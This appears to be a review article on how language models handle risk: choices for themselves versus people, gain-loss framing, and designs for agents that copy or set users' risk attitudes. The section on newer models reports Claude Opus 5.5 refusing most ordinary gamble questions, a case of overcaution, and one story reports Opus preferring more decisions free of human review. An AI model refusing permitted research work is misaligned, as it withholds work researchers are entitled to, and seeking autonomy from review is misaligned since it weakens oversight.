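| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI | Change from itself to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 | −1.84 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 | −1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 | −1.12 |
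| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 | −0.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 | −0.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 | −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 0 |

Kimi, GLM and Opus were clearly more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. The differences for Llama and Gemini were also statistically significant, but smaller than one step of the ladder. When the sure option was 10 tokens, Llama mostly gambled for itself and mostly took the sure tokens for a person. A risk-neutral model could make either choice. The last four models in the table made no meaningful distinction between themselves and a person.

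When the recipient was another AI, every score fell between 9.18 and 9.86. Opus took more risk for another AI than for itself, while Kimi and Llama took less. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that the models whose choices depend on the recipient treat other AIs as risk neutral or risk seeking. The scores support only "risk neutral", since none is above 10.

It is less clear whether these models are unusually cautious for people or unusually bold for themselves. GLM was most cautious in another part of the study, where the researchers offered gambles in dollars and named no recipient. There it valued an even chance of $8 or nothing at about $2.75, which is 69% of the gamble's expected value. In the token game, it valued the gamble at 83% of expected value when choosing for a person and 95% when choosing for itself.

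### Adding money and raising the stakes

The researchers then made each token worth $10 when the models chose for a person, which turned the gamble into an even chance of $200. This lowered the certainty equivalent by 0.67 tokens for Gemini, 0.35 for DeepSeek and 0.25 for Sonnet, so two of the models that had treated a person like themselves became slightly more cautious. The certainty equivalent rose by 0.39 tokens for Kimi and did not change reliably for Opus, GLM, Llama and GPT-5.6.

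The tokens gave AI recipients either extra processors or stronger steering of their future answers towards helpful behaviour. Opus became 1.06 tokens more cautious for itself when steering was at stake, which brought its score to about 8.0, almost the same as its score for a person. The original gap between the two scores may therefore have arisen because worthless tokens seemed to matter more to a person than to a language model.

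| Model | Gap between itself and a person, no consequence | Gap with steering for itself and money for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.84 | about 0.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.16 | about 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | about 0.2 |

This comparison is rough because steering and money are different. Mikaelson and colleagues never offered a model money for itself, so they could not compare the same payoff across recipients, as experiments on people do.

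Larger sums had a clearer effect. In a separate test, the researchers raised the expected value of the gamble from $10 to $10 million. The largest gamble was an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Sonnet would accept a sure payment of about $7.6 million instead of this gamble, giving up about 24% of the expected value, compared with about 10% at the $10 level. Opus and Gemini gave up about 15%, compared with about 5%, and GPT-5.6 gave up about 8%, compared with nothing. Llama and Qwen stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. The researchers reported results for only these six models.

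This caution may be sensible. In Bernoulli's formula, a person's well-being grows with the logarithm of their wealth. Someone with $100,000 who followed it would be practically risk neutral about $10 and would accept about $8.7 million instead of the largest gamble. That is close to what Opus and Gemini did, although the formula does not explain their caution at $10. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate a dislike of risk from the view that extra money matters less the more someone has.

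They suggest that the models may be copying people, who also tend to become more cautious as the stakes rise, or that safety training may have taught the models to be careful when a lot is at stake. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, give some support to the second explanation. They trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, and it then gave risk averse responses 98% of the time. The original model had mostly been risk neutral. But Mistral 7B is old and small, so we can learn little from this result about how companies train their models now.

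Whatever the cause, an agent that a user tries out with $1,000 may be more cautious with their retirement savings. The test with larger sums did not vary the recipient, so it does not show whether the gap between a model's choices for itself and for a person also grows with the stakes.

### Why do newer models give steadier answers?

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The newer models' answers also depended less on irrelevant details, such as which option came first.

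The researchers think both changes happened because newer models increasingly decide by expected value. A model that compares the gamble's expected value of 10 tokens with the sure amount will reach the same answer whatever the wording of the question. In support of this, older models were closer to risk neutral when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

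The team put four recent models through a harder test, with 37 rewrites of the prompt and 31 added sentences such as "It is a Tuesday." The answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed. Opus 5 was much less steady. Its certainty equivalent moved by 0.95 tokens when the order of the options changed, and by 1.46 when it saw the sure amounts together instead of one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus the most stable of the four, but its figures measure variation, so they show the opposite.)

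The gap of 1.12 tokens between Opus's choices for itself and for a person is smaller than the effect of that change in layout. The layout was the same for every recipient, so it did not create the gap, but a differently designed prompt might well make the gap larger or smaller.

The researchers refined their explanation after examining the models' written reasoning. They collected 13,538 replies in which older and newer models had chosen the option with the lower expected value, and had two other models classify the reasons. Most of the older models nearly always stated the expected value and rarely got it wrong, but then let the details of the story outweigh it. Newer models did this less often. Among replies that chose the higher expected value, the share that ignored the story altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. So the older models could already calculate expected value,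 but newer models base their choices on it more often. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

Models can also give steady answers without choosing by expected value. When a story said that a low result would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, models chose cautiously, and they were just as cautious when the wording changed. The researchers suggest that any single clear rule makes a model's answers steady.

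Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, reached a similar conclusion about expected value after testing 20 models on three pairs of gambles. The choices of the leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, correlated at 0.86 or above with those of an ideal chooser who maximises expected payoff, compared with below 0.5 for the leading conversational models. When Ge and colleagues compared closely related versions of openly available models, training in mathematical reasoning seemed to explain the difference.

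Other results suggest that the trend depends on the task. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), all twelve models were risk averse when they chose between investments. They had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing first. But the lack of room for arithmetic cannot fully explain their risk aversion, because the prompt stated each option's expected return and a risk neutral model only had to pick the higher number.

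Mikaelson and colleagues also found that investment was an exception. In 12 of their 13 realistic stories, GPT-5.6, Gemini and DeepSeek chose much as they did in bare gambles, but all three were more cautious when choosing a fund for teachers' pensions. The models may have been repeating standard investment advice. Another possible explanation is that their training links a duty to the teachers with prudence, but the stories about patients, farmers and schoolchildren also involved other people and did not make the models more cautious.

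Opus was strongly risk averse in six of the stories, most of all in one about its own independence. It preferred a guarantee of making 14 out of every 100 decisions without human review to an even chance of making 80 or 10. It explained that it did not value independence for its own sake. If so, the choice reveals little about its attitude to risk, because the test assumes that the decider wants more of what is offered.

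*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) found more consistency across tasks. Six models steered a drone, sorted patients by urgency and invested money. Five of them ranked in almost the same order, from most to least cautious, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The models also covered a narrower range of attitudes than 100 people did, so a user with an unusual attitude to risk may not find a model that shares it.

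### Caution, or a prediction about people?

When a model chose for a person in the token game, the prompt asked it to estimate that person's preferences. The model could therefore have scored lower because it predicted that people are cautious, without taking any special care with other people's tokens.

Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas, an even chance of 20 tokens is worth about 7.5 tokens to a typical person. Kimi and Opus gave similar values, 7.76 and 7.98, as they would if they were predicting a person's choice. If they were, the models that stayed at 9.5 need explaining, because they had the same instruction and apparently made no allowance for how people choose. They may have assumed that a person would be risk neutral about worthless tokens.

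In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave two older OpenAI models the age, sex, education, income and city of about 1,300 people and asked them to predict each person's choices between lotteries. Both models predicted more cautious choices than the people had made. An agent with the same bias would be too careful with its user's money even if it tried to choose exactly as the user would.

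Information about the user might help. According to *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), earlier research found that a client's stated risk tolerance affects a language model's financial advice about three times as strongly as it affects human advisers' advice. Mikaelson and colleagues told the models nothing about the person's tastes, so their results concern a model's default assumptions about people in general.

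To separate prediction from caution, researchers could ask models both to choose for someone else and to predict what the other would choose, as Stone and colleagues did with students. If a model chose more cautiously than it predicted the other would, it would be applying its own rule about other people's risks.

Mikaelson and colleagues had expected more caution for people, partly because they took the meta-analysis by Batteux and colleagues to show that humans are often more risk averse for others. The pooled results show this for medical choices and financial losses. In choices where only gains were possible, as in the token game, people took slightly more risk for others, if anything. Kimi, GLM and Opus therefore moved in the opposite direction from the human average.

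The token game also cannot show whether models have a stronger or weaker gain–loss pattern when they choose for a person. It had no losses, and every gamble had even odds, so Kimi's lower score for a person is consistent with both amplification and general caution. The results do count against attenuation in these three models, because attenuation would have kept their scores for a person close to risk neutrality.

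### Newer models and shared outcomes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now have newer models than the ones in the table, and the trend towards risk neutrality may not continue in them. Mikaelson and colleagues tried to include Claude Opus 5.5, but it refused too many questions, whereas Opus 5 had refused none. Opus 5.5 refused every choice for itself and 69% of the choices for a person when the tokens had no consequence. It refused least often when choosing for another AI. The wording seems to have mattered more than the decision. In the story about independence, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

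Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, ran a later experiment with shared payoffs but an older model, Llama 3.3. Copies of the model searched for food at nine locations, where a larger reward came with a greater risk of loss from a predator attack. The copies played first alone and then in pairs. Each pair ended up at the midpoint of its two choices and shared the outcome equally. The researchers told some copies to be cautious and others to be bold, and compared them with 764 people who had done the same task.

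Both the copies and the people moved towards their partner's level of risk, but the copies gave less weight to the partner's outcome (0.21, compared with 0.34 for people). For 42% of the copies, the estimated weight was zero or below. Sharing the outcome made little difference to average caution. Copies without instructions about risk chose an average location of 4.26 alone and 4.01 when paired, while people averaged 4.94 alone and 4.85 when paired. Everyone played alone first, so these small changes could come from practice. Okada and colleagues paired models only with other models, so no model chose for a person.

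## Language models and gain or loss wording

The token game had no losses. Other studies from 2026 included them, but their results seem to conflict. In one, the wording greatly changed models' choices, and in another it changed about a third of their advice. Yet another found that models that reason before answering hardly react to the difference between gains and losses. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each team varied.

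### A sure option described as a gain or a loss

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave models four stories. A disease threatened 600 people, a $600,000 reserve fund was at risk, a storm threatened 600 pieces of city equipment, and a wildfire threatened 600 hectares of forest. In each story, a sure option saved a third of what was at risk, while a gamble saved everything or nothing. The gamble had a 1-in-3 chance of success in the disease and storm stories, which gave both options the same expected value. In the other two, its chance of success was unknown but plausibly between 10% and 50%.

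Every story came in a gain frame and a loss frame. The disease story, for example, described the sure option as either saving 200 people or letting 400 die. Models were told that they were taking part in a decision-making study and had to answer with a single letter. Each model answered each version 30 times, which gave 120 choices per frame.

In other runs, the models could first read up to two, three or four of seven information cards about the options. The table shows how often the models chose the sure option without cards, and the gap between the two frames with and without cards.

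| Model | Sure option, gain frame | Sure option, loss frame | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 points | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 points | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 points | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 points | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 points | 15 | 9 | 6 |
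| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 points | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Without cards, the first four models in the table mostly took the sure option in the gain frame and mostly gambled in the loss frame. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal with the Disease Problem, where the share of respondents who took the sure option differed by 50 percentage points between the frames. GPT-4o and Gemini also gambled more in the loss frame, but they still usually took the sure option.

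These figures depend heavily on the exact wording of the stories. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased them while keeping the numbers and the frame, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

### Did the information reduce the framing effect?

With two cards, the gap was smaller in every model. With more cards, it kept shrinking in some models but grew again in Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini. Chandramouli and Gernand treated a gap as negligible if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Only two of the 18 results with cards met that standard: Qwen3 with two cards and GPT-4.1 with four.

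The change in format, rather than the information itself, may have caused the improvement. Without cards, a model answered straight away, while with cards it first requested specific ones and then made its choice in a second step.

The cards also favoured the sure option. In the disease story, they added that the gamble would take about two weeks to work and might have unknown side effects. Models already took the sure option almost every time in the gain frame, so these reasons could hardly change their choices. In the loss frame, the same reasons could make a model gamble less, which would narrow the gap between frames even if the model remained just as sensitive to wording.

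Another possibility is that the cards helped by completing the descriptions. Each story mentioned only what the sure option would save or only what it would lose. DeKay and Dou studied this kind of mismatch in people. One card restated what each option could save, and another what each could lose.

None of this was enough for GPT-4o-mini. With a limit of four cards, it read both of those cards in at least four out of five runs, so it usually saw both wordings and extra reasons to avoid the gamble. It still gambled in about two thirds of its loss-frame choices.

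Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the stories and cards to 198 students at Penn State University. When students had opened at most one card, they took the sure option in 69% of gain-frame decisions and 49% of loss-frame decisions. When they had opened more cards, there was no clear gap between the frames.

Students chose how many cards to open, so this does not show that reading the cards made them less sensitive to wording. They also opened fewer in the loss-frame stories, which always came last, so tiredness may have played a part. Combining all 792 decisions avoids this self-selection problem, and students then took the sure option 67% of the time in the gain frame and 56% in the loss frame. The 11-point gap could still reflect topic and order as well as wording, because students saw the disease and the fund only as gains, and the storm and the wildfire only as losses.

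### Do models recognise the textbook problem?

After GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had read cards, nearly all of their remaining framing effect came from the disease story worded in terms of deaths. GPT-4.1 took the sure option in 66 of 90 runs of that version and GPT-4o in 59, while both took it in at least 96% of runs of every other version. The story is very close to the Disease Problem, which appears in many textbooks and articles. The models may have learned the usual human answer from those texts, or they may have reacted to the mention of deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test either explanation.

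*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports a test in which a model called Jev gave a probability for each option in an original framing problem and an edited version. Loss wording raised the probability Jev gave to the gamble by 34 percentage points in the original problem but lowered it by 11 points in the edited one. The results fit the idea that familiar text triggers the usual human pattern, although the editing may have changed something else that mattered.

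Little of this effect showed in Jev's final choices. In the original problem's loss frame, Jev took the gamble in only 15 of 500 answers. A test that recorded only choices would have found almost no sensitivity to wording.

But recognition is unlikely to explain all the results. With cards, GPT-4o-mini was most sensitive to wording in the reserve fund story, which is much less like the textbook problem. It chose the sure option in 90 of 90 runs in the gain frame and 19 of 90 in the loss frame.

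### The same odds in a request for advice

People often ask a model for advice and then make the decision themselves. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup and asks what to do. The two versions describe the odds as follows:

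- *Gain wording:* "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome"
- *Loss wording:* "a 40% chance that it will not lead to a positive financial outcome"

The researchers used four probabilities of success, from 20% to 80%, and asked seven models to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". They also included a neutral wording, for a total of 2,880 prompts. The recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of the 6,644 matched sets with usable answers. Of these changes, 98% were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.6% of all matched sets switched between "yes" and "no".

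| Advice with gain wording | Advice with loss wording | Matched sets |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 |
| Other changes | | 171 |

Loss wording therefore usually made the advice less favourable to the proposed action, but in the stories about 600 people or hectares, it made models more willing to gamble. The likely reason is that models moved away from whichever option the wording made less attractive. "400 people will die" makes the sure option sound bad, while the gamble still offers a chance that nobody dies. In the startup example, the loss wording describes the risky investment, and the prompt does not mention a sure loss that the user could escape by investing.

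Random variation cannot explain most of the changes in advice. In a smaller test with three models, answers to the same wording differed in about 7% of comparisons, while answers to different wordings differed in about 34%. The effect was also larger when success was less likely. Loss wording raised the models' risk ratings by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 points when it was 80%. This makes sense, because the loss version presents a 20% chance of success as an 80% chance of failure.

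Zhang and colleagues reduced the changes to 6.7% by rewriting each prompt to state both probabilities. This made the gain and loss versions identical, so the remaining changes were ordinary variation between answers. A company could use this method to standardise questions before a model receives them, but it does not make the model less sensitive to wording. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and ignore the wording is a better test of whether that sensitivity can be reduced, and it lowered the changes only from 34% to 23%.

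### Does reasoning protect a model from wording?

Ge and colleagues concluded that reasoning models are insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models are highly sensitive to it. They used three pairs of gambles, each with a gain version and a loss version, and also gave them to 360 people in the United States. In one pair, the gain version offered an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a sure gain of 3,500. The loss version offered an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a sure loss of 3,500.

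This changes the outcomes as well as the words. Ge and colleagues' measure of "frame consistency" also scores a complete reversal between gains and losses as perfectly consistent. The table shows the measure's scores for three hypothetical decision-makers facing that pair.

| Decider | Choice with gains | Choice with losses | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows expected value | gamble | sure loss | 1 |
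| Shows the gain–loss pattern | sure gain | gamble | 1 |
| Always avoids the gamble | sure gain | sure loss | 0 |

A decider with a strong gain–loss pattern therefore gets the full score, and one who is cautious with both gains and losses gets zero. The reasoning models' high scores do not show that they would ignore a change of wording. They probably did not have the usual human pattern in these gambles, but the evidence for this is that their choices were close to those of a decider who maximises expected value, not their consistency score.

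Ge and colleagues' results therefore conflict less with Chandramouli and Gernand's than they seem to. Both studies tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Ge and colleagues classed as conversational models. Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models and turned off Gemini's option to think before answering. They cited Ge and colleagues' result to explain why they left reasoning models out, but that result does not show how such models respond to rewording.

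The type of problem could also matter. In Ge and colleagues' bare gambles, one option always had a higher expected value, so a model could find a clear answer by calculating. In the disease and storm stories, the options have equal expected values, so the wording could influence the choice of even a model that calculates perfectly.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, also found that thinking before answering brings models closer to choosing by expected value. With thinking on, the small model Qwen3-4B switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. But when the prompt told the model to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, even with thinking on. Tak and colleagues suggest that reasoning may even help a model justify following the emotion.

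The advice results are more direct evidence that reasoning models can react to gain and loss wording. In Ge and colleagues' study, two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, each changed their recommendation in 33% of matched sets. GPT-4.1-mini, which answers directly, did so in 29%. GPT-4o-mini had by far the highest rate, at 63%.

Models could not answer these questions by calculating expected value, because the prompts gave the chance of a positive outcome but not how good or bad the possible outcomes would be. Reasoning may make a model steady mainly when the problem gives enough information to calculate an answer. An experimenter could test this by giving reasoning models the disease and storm stories, first with options of equal expected value and then with one option slightly better.

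### Loss aversion close to 1

A model can be sensitive to loss wording without being loss averse. Marks and Vollberg measured loss aversion in nine models using gambles with an even chance of winning one amount or losing another. The stakes ranged from £0.20 to £12, and the models chose for themselves. Their estimated loss-aversion factors ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, with seven of the nine between 1.03 and 1.19. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest factor, though its choices did not fit prospect theory well.

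A factor of 1 means no loss aversion. For people, the 1992 estimate was 2.25, and Marks and Vollberg cite a recent meta-analytic estimate of about 1.96. The difference between people and models may be smaller at such low stakes, since Ert and Erev found that loss aversion is more likely at higher stakes.

GPT-4o-mini had a loss-aversion factor of 0.88, so it gave losses slightly less weight than gains. Its choices still differed by 60 points between the gain and loss frames in Chandramouli and Gernand's stories. Both results can hold because loss aversion doesn't affect choices when every option is a loss.

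When Marks and Vollberg asked about one outcome at a time, most models rated the feeling of a win as more intense than the feeling of a loss of the same size. When two of the models rated all the outcomes together, the difference shrank or disappeared, and for one of them it reversed. The way a researcher asks the question can therefore change how much weight models appear to give gains and losses.

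### From advice to action

An adviser can say "uncertain" and leave the decision to the user, but an agent has to act, wait or ask. How often wording would change an agent's behaviour therefore depends on what the agent does when it is uncertain. We can make a rough estimate from Zhang and colleagues' counts if we assume that an agent would act on the same judgments it gives as advice.

- An agent that acts only on a clear "yes" would behave differently in about 11% to 13% of the matched sets.
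- An agent that acts unless the answer is "no" would behave differently in about 20% to 22%.

Both figures are lower than the 32% for advice, because some changes of category would not change the action. For example, the first agent would do nothing whether the answer was "uncertain" or "no". But a change that affects the user's bank account may matter more than a change in advice, which the user can question before acting. The assumption also needs testing, since a model might advise one thing and do another.

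None of these studies varied both the wording and the recipient. Chandramouli and Gernand's models chose for communities and organisations, Zhang and colleagues' models advised users about their own lives, and Marks and Vollberg's models chose for themselves. The tasks differed too much for a comparison between the studies to show whether the recipient had an effect.

A direct test for amplification or attenuation would give a model the same choice in both frames, once for itself and once for a user. It would need to describe every option completely and use stories that do not resemble the Disease Problem.

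## A proposal: AI agents as proxies for users or as tools with a set risk level

Suppose Nate and Kate both value dinner at the old restaurant at 10 points, dinner at the new one at 22, and no dinner at 0. If the chance of getting a table at the new restaurant is even, trying it is worth 11 points on average. An AI agent that always maximised expected value would therefore send them both to the new restaurant, and Kate, who prefers the certain table, would have reason to complain.

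Clatterbuck and colleagues propose two ways to design such an agent. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk, so it books the new restaurant for Nate and the old one for Kate. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk level that its developer sets or limits. Nate and Kate might get the same tool, or each might choose from a menu of more and less cautious ones.

A proxy agent needs some way to represent the difference between them. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, uses a formula that keeps a person's attitude to risk separate from how much they value each outcome. For a gamble with two outcomes, it is

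value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r(p) is the weight the person gives that outcome. Someone who maximises expected value, as Nate might, has r(p) = p. A cautious person gives the better outcome a weight lower than p. If Kate's weight is p², the new restaurant is worth 0.25 × 22 = 5.5 points to her, so she books the old one.

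### Should the agent copy its user?

The two designs rest on different views of what an agent is for and why attitudes to risk matter.

| | Proxy agent | Off-the-shelf tool |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent is | The user's representative | A means to good results |
| Why the user's attitude to risk matters | For its own sake | Only as a way of getting what the user wants |
| How the user keeps control | The developer fits the agent to the user | The user chooses among agents with known risk levels |
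| How the user can predict its choices | By knowing their own mind | By checking its track record |

A similar distinction applies to people who act for others. A lawyer or personal assistant represents a client, so other people treat the representative's actions as the client's own, while a doctor or travel agent serves a client without representing them. Clatterbuck and colleagues find copying most plausible for representatives, such as an AI agent that sends emails and arranges meetings in its user's name.

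Financial advisers are closer to the tool model, because they usually offer a few ready-made portfolios. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a comparison by the broker Charles Schwab, based on market data from 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio with 30% in shares would have returned 8.1% a year, with a maximum loss of 14%. An aggressive portfolio with 80% in shares would have returned 10.0% a year, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Clients can choose between these portfolios without anyone measuring their exact attitude to risk. An adviser can refuse to help a client put all their savings into cryptocurrency, but can't stop the client from doing it.

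It is harder to say whether a mismatch harms the user. An adviser might secretly bet a cautious client's retirement savings and win. The client has lost nothing if they were cautious only to protect the money, but the adviser has still wronged them if they also care about avoiding such risks for its own sake.

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma (2023) argues that the case for copying depends largely on this distinction. In one example, a patient can either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18, an average loss of 1.8 years. A doctor who gambles for a cautious patient is still pursuing what the patient wants, more years of life. If the patient's caution is only a means to that end, it is unclear why the doctor has to share it. A cautious person might even prefer a bolder representative. Respect for the patient's autonomy could still require copying,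 perhaps because attitudes to risk are part of who someone is, but Thoma finds this argument doubtful.

People who choose for others don't seem to feel bound to choose as those others would. Thoma cites the meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found that people's predictions of what others would choose have little to do with what they choose for them.

A developer who wants an agent to copy the user must still decide which of the user's choices it should copy. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that many people would refuse one coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but would be more willing to accept 100 of them. Each toss gains $125 on average, and the chance of being behind after 100 tosses is only about 7%. An agent that copied the refusal every time would turn down a series of bets that the user might have welcomed. Similarly, a long run of safe choices about savings may leave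 a cautious person with less in retirement than they would want.

### Learning a user's attitude to risk

Clatterbuck and colleagues compare three ways of fitting an agent to its user. In imitation learning, the agent learns from records of what the user does, such as how early Kate gets to the airport. With direct instruction, Kate tells the agent to be careful. In preference modelling, she rates or compares options, and the agent learns a formula that predicts her answers.

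These methods need different kinds of data, which vary in quality. Records of real choices, such as trades in an investment app, closely resemble the choices the agent will make. But they rarely show which alternatives the user considered, so the agent may assume that the user rejected an option they never noticed. Poor memory and a wish to look good distort people's accounts of particular past decisions.

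A general question seems to work better. Dohmen and co-authors asked roughly 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks. They found that the answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's overall attitude to risk and helped predict behaviour in experiments with real money.

The most natural way to model a user's preferences would be to ask lottery questions like those in the experiments on self–other differences. A travel program might ask Kate to choose between two flights. One has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16, while the other has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so choosing the steadier flight would suggest that Kate is cautious.

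Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on such questions when the choices are hypothetical. In experiments by Holt and Laury, people became more cautious as real stakes rose but not as hypothetical stakes rose, so they seem to underestimate how cautious they would be when the stakes are real. Which people appear more cautious than others also depends on how they are asked. An agent fitted closely to its user's answers might therefore reflect how the questions were asked more than the user's attitude to risk.

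Their alternative is to ask users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and then match them with one of five ready-made agents. For an international flight, the agent for people who answer 0 or 1 would get them to the airport six hours early. The middle agent would allow three hours, and the most risk-tolerant would allow one. Each agent could then adjust to its user, but what it learned about flights would not change how it handled the user's money.

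A single score is simple, but it cannot capture the gain–loss pattern. Someone with that pattern and someone who is risk neutral might both answer 5, yet they would want different choices from an agent. In support of a general score, Dohmen and co-authors found that one common factor explained about 60% of the variation in people's self-rated willingness to take risks across areas such as health, driving and money. But Tversky and Kahneman saw no sign of such a general trait in their students' choices. An agent could ask about gains and losses separately, but it would then have to deal with users whose answers change with the wording alone.

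### How well do fitted agents match their users?

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested AI agents with 267 US adults. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, received the person's choices, and another received the instructions. The person and both agents then chose separately from 13 new pairs. Either agent's choices could determine the person's bonus, so people had a reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

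The agent given the person's past choices matched 74% of their new choices, and the agent given written instructions matched 71%. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13. With only two past choices, the agent did as well as it did with written instructions. The results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The main problem with the instructions was that people found them hard to write. When Ellis and Huang had an AI write them instead, the agents did about as well as agents given past choices. Past choices worked better for about half the participants, instructions worked better for a quarter, and the rest did equally well with both. People could not tell which would work better for them, and when they had to pick one agent to choose for them, they picked the more accurate one no more often than chance.

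Past choices helped most with people whose preferences break the rules of expected utility. Such a person might prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet the same person might prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, so "play it safe" would describe only the first choice.

The experiment partly answers the objection to lottery questions, since a few of them were as informative to an agent as a person's own description. But these choices could affect people's pay, unlike the hypothetical ones that Clatterbuck and colleagues distrust. The agents also had to predict only other lottery choices, and they might do worse with choices about flights or savings. Some mismatches may reflect people's own inconsistency, so even a perfect copy of a person would probably score below 100%.

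Wang, Li and Chen (2025) tested much smaller models in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, and past choices were less useful to these models. The aim was to make each model choose as a given formula would, using six formulas, one of them based on prospect theory. Putting up to 40 sample choices in the prompt did not help, but training the models on such choices did. With the more successful of two training methods, the models matched the formulas' choices about 85% to 98% of the time. However, a formula is easier to copy than a person, and the training changed the models' answers about financial risks much more than those about health or leisure. Training a separate model for every user can also be expensive (*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, 2026).

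Simply telling a model to be cautious or bold takes less work, but the effects are hard to control. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports a test of models in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever your attitude to risk. Models bid somewhat too low without any instruction about risk, and when the prompt told them to be risk averse, the average shortfall grew by about three quarters. This supports Clatterbuck and colleagues' warning that models tend to apply instructions too broadly.

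*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) reports another auction experiment, in which models set much the same minimum prices whether or not they were told to be risk averse. The models may already have been cautious, so a developer needs to know how cautious a model is by default before telling it to be more careful.

Developers can also adjust a model's internal activity. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) added a fixed pattern of numbers to the activity of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. Depending on its sign, the pattern made the model bolder or more cautious in a set of gambles that included both gains and losses. This adjustment would suit a tool with a set risk level. It would be less suitable for copying a user with the gain–loss pattern, because the model would need opposite adjustments for likely gains and likely losses.

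### Caution when the user's attitude is unknown

An agent may have to choose before it has learned anything about its user. Buchak argues that people in this position should be cautious. Suppose an acquaintance has a sore shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but help a pulled muscle a little. You could reasonably choose either for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for the acquaintance unless you know they would take the risk.

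She does not treat all unknown preferences this way. If you are buying someone ice cream, you can go by whether most people prefer chocolate or vanilla. But if a sizeable minority of people would refuse the heat, you may not use it just because most would accept it. By this reasoning, an AI agent should not simply assume that a new user shares the average user's attitude to risk.

Buchak's default is the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This rules out extreme caution, such as never driving for fear of an accident, but she accepts that there is no precise line, so a developer would have to draw one. If r(p) = p² and each euro counts equally, a 90% chance of €12 is worth €9.72, so an agent would choose it over a sure €9. If r(p) = p³, the same chance is worth €8.75, and the agent would take the sure €9.

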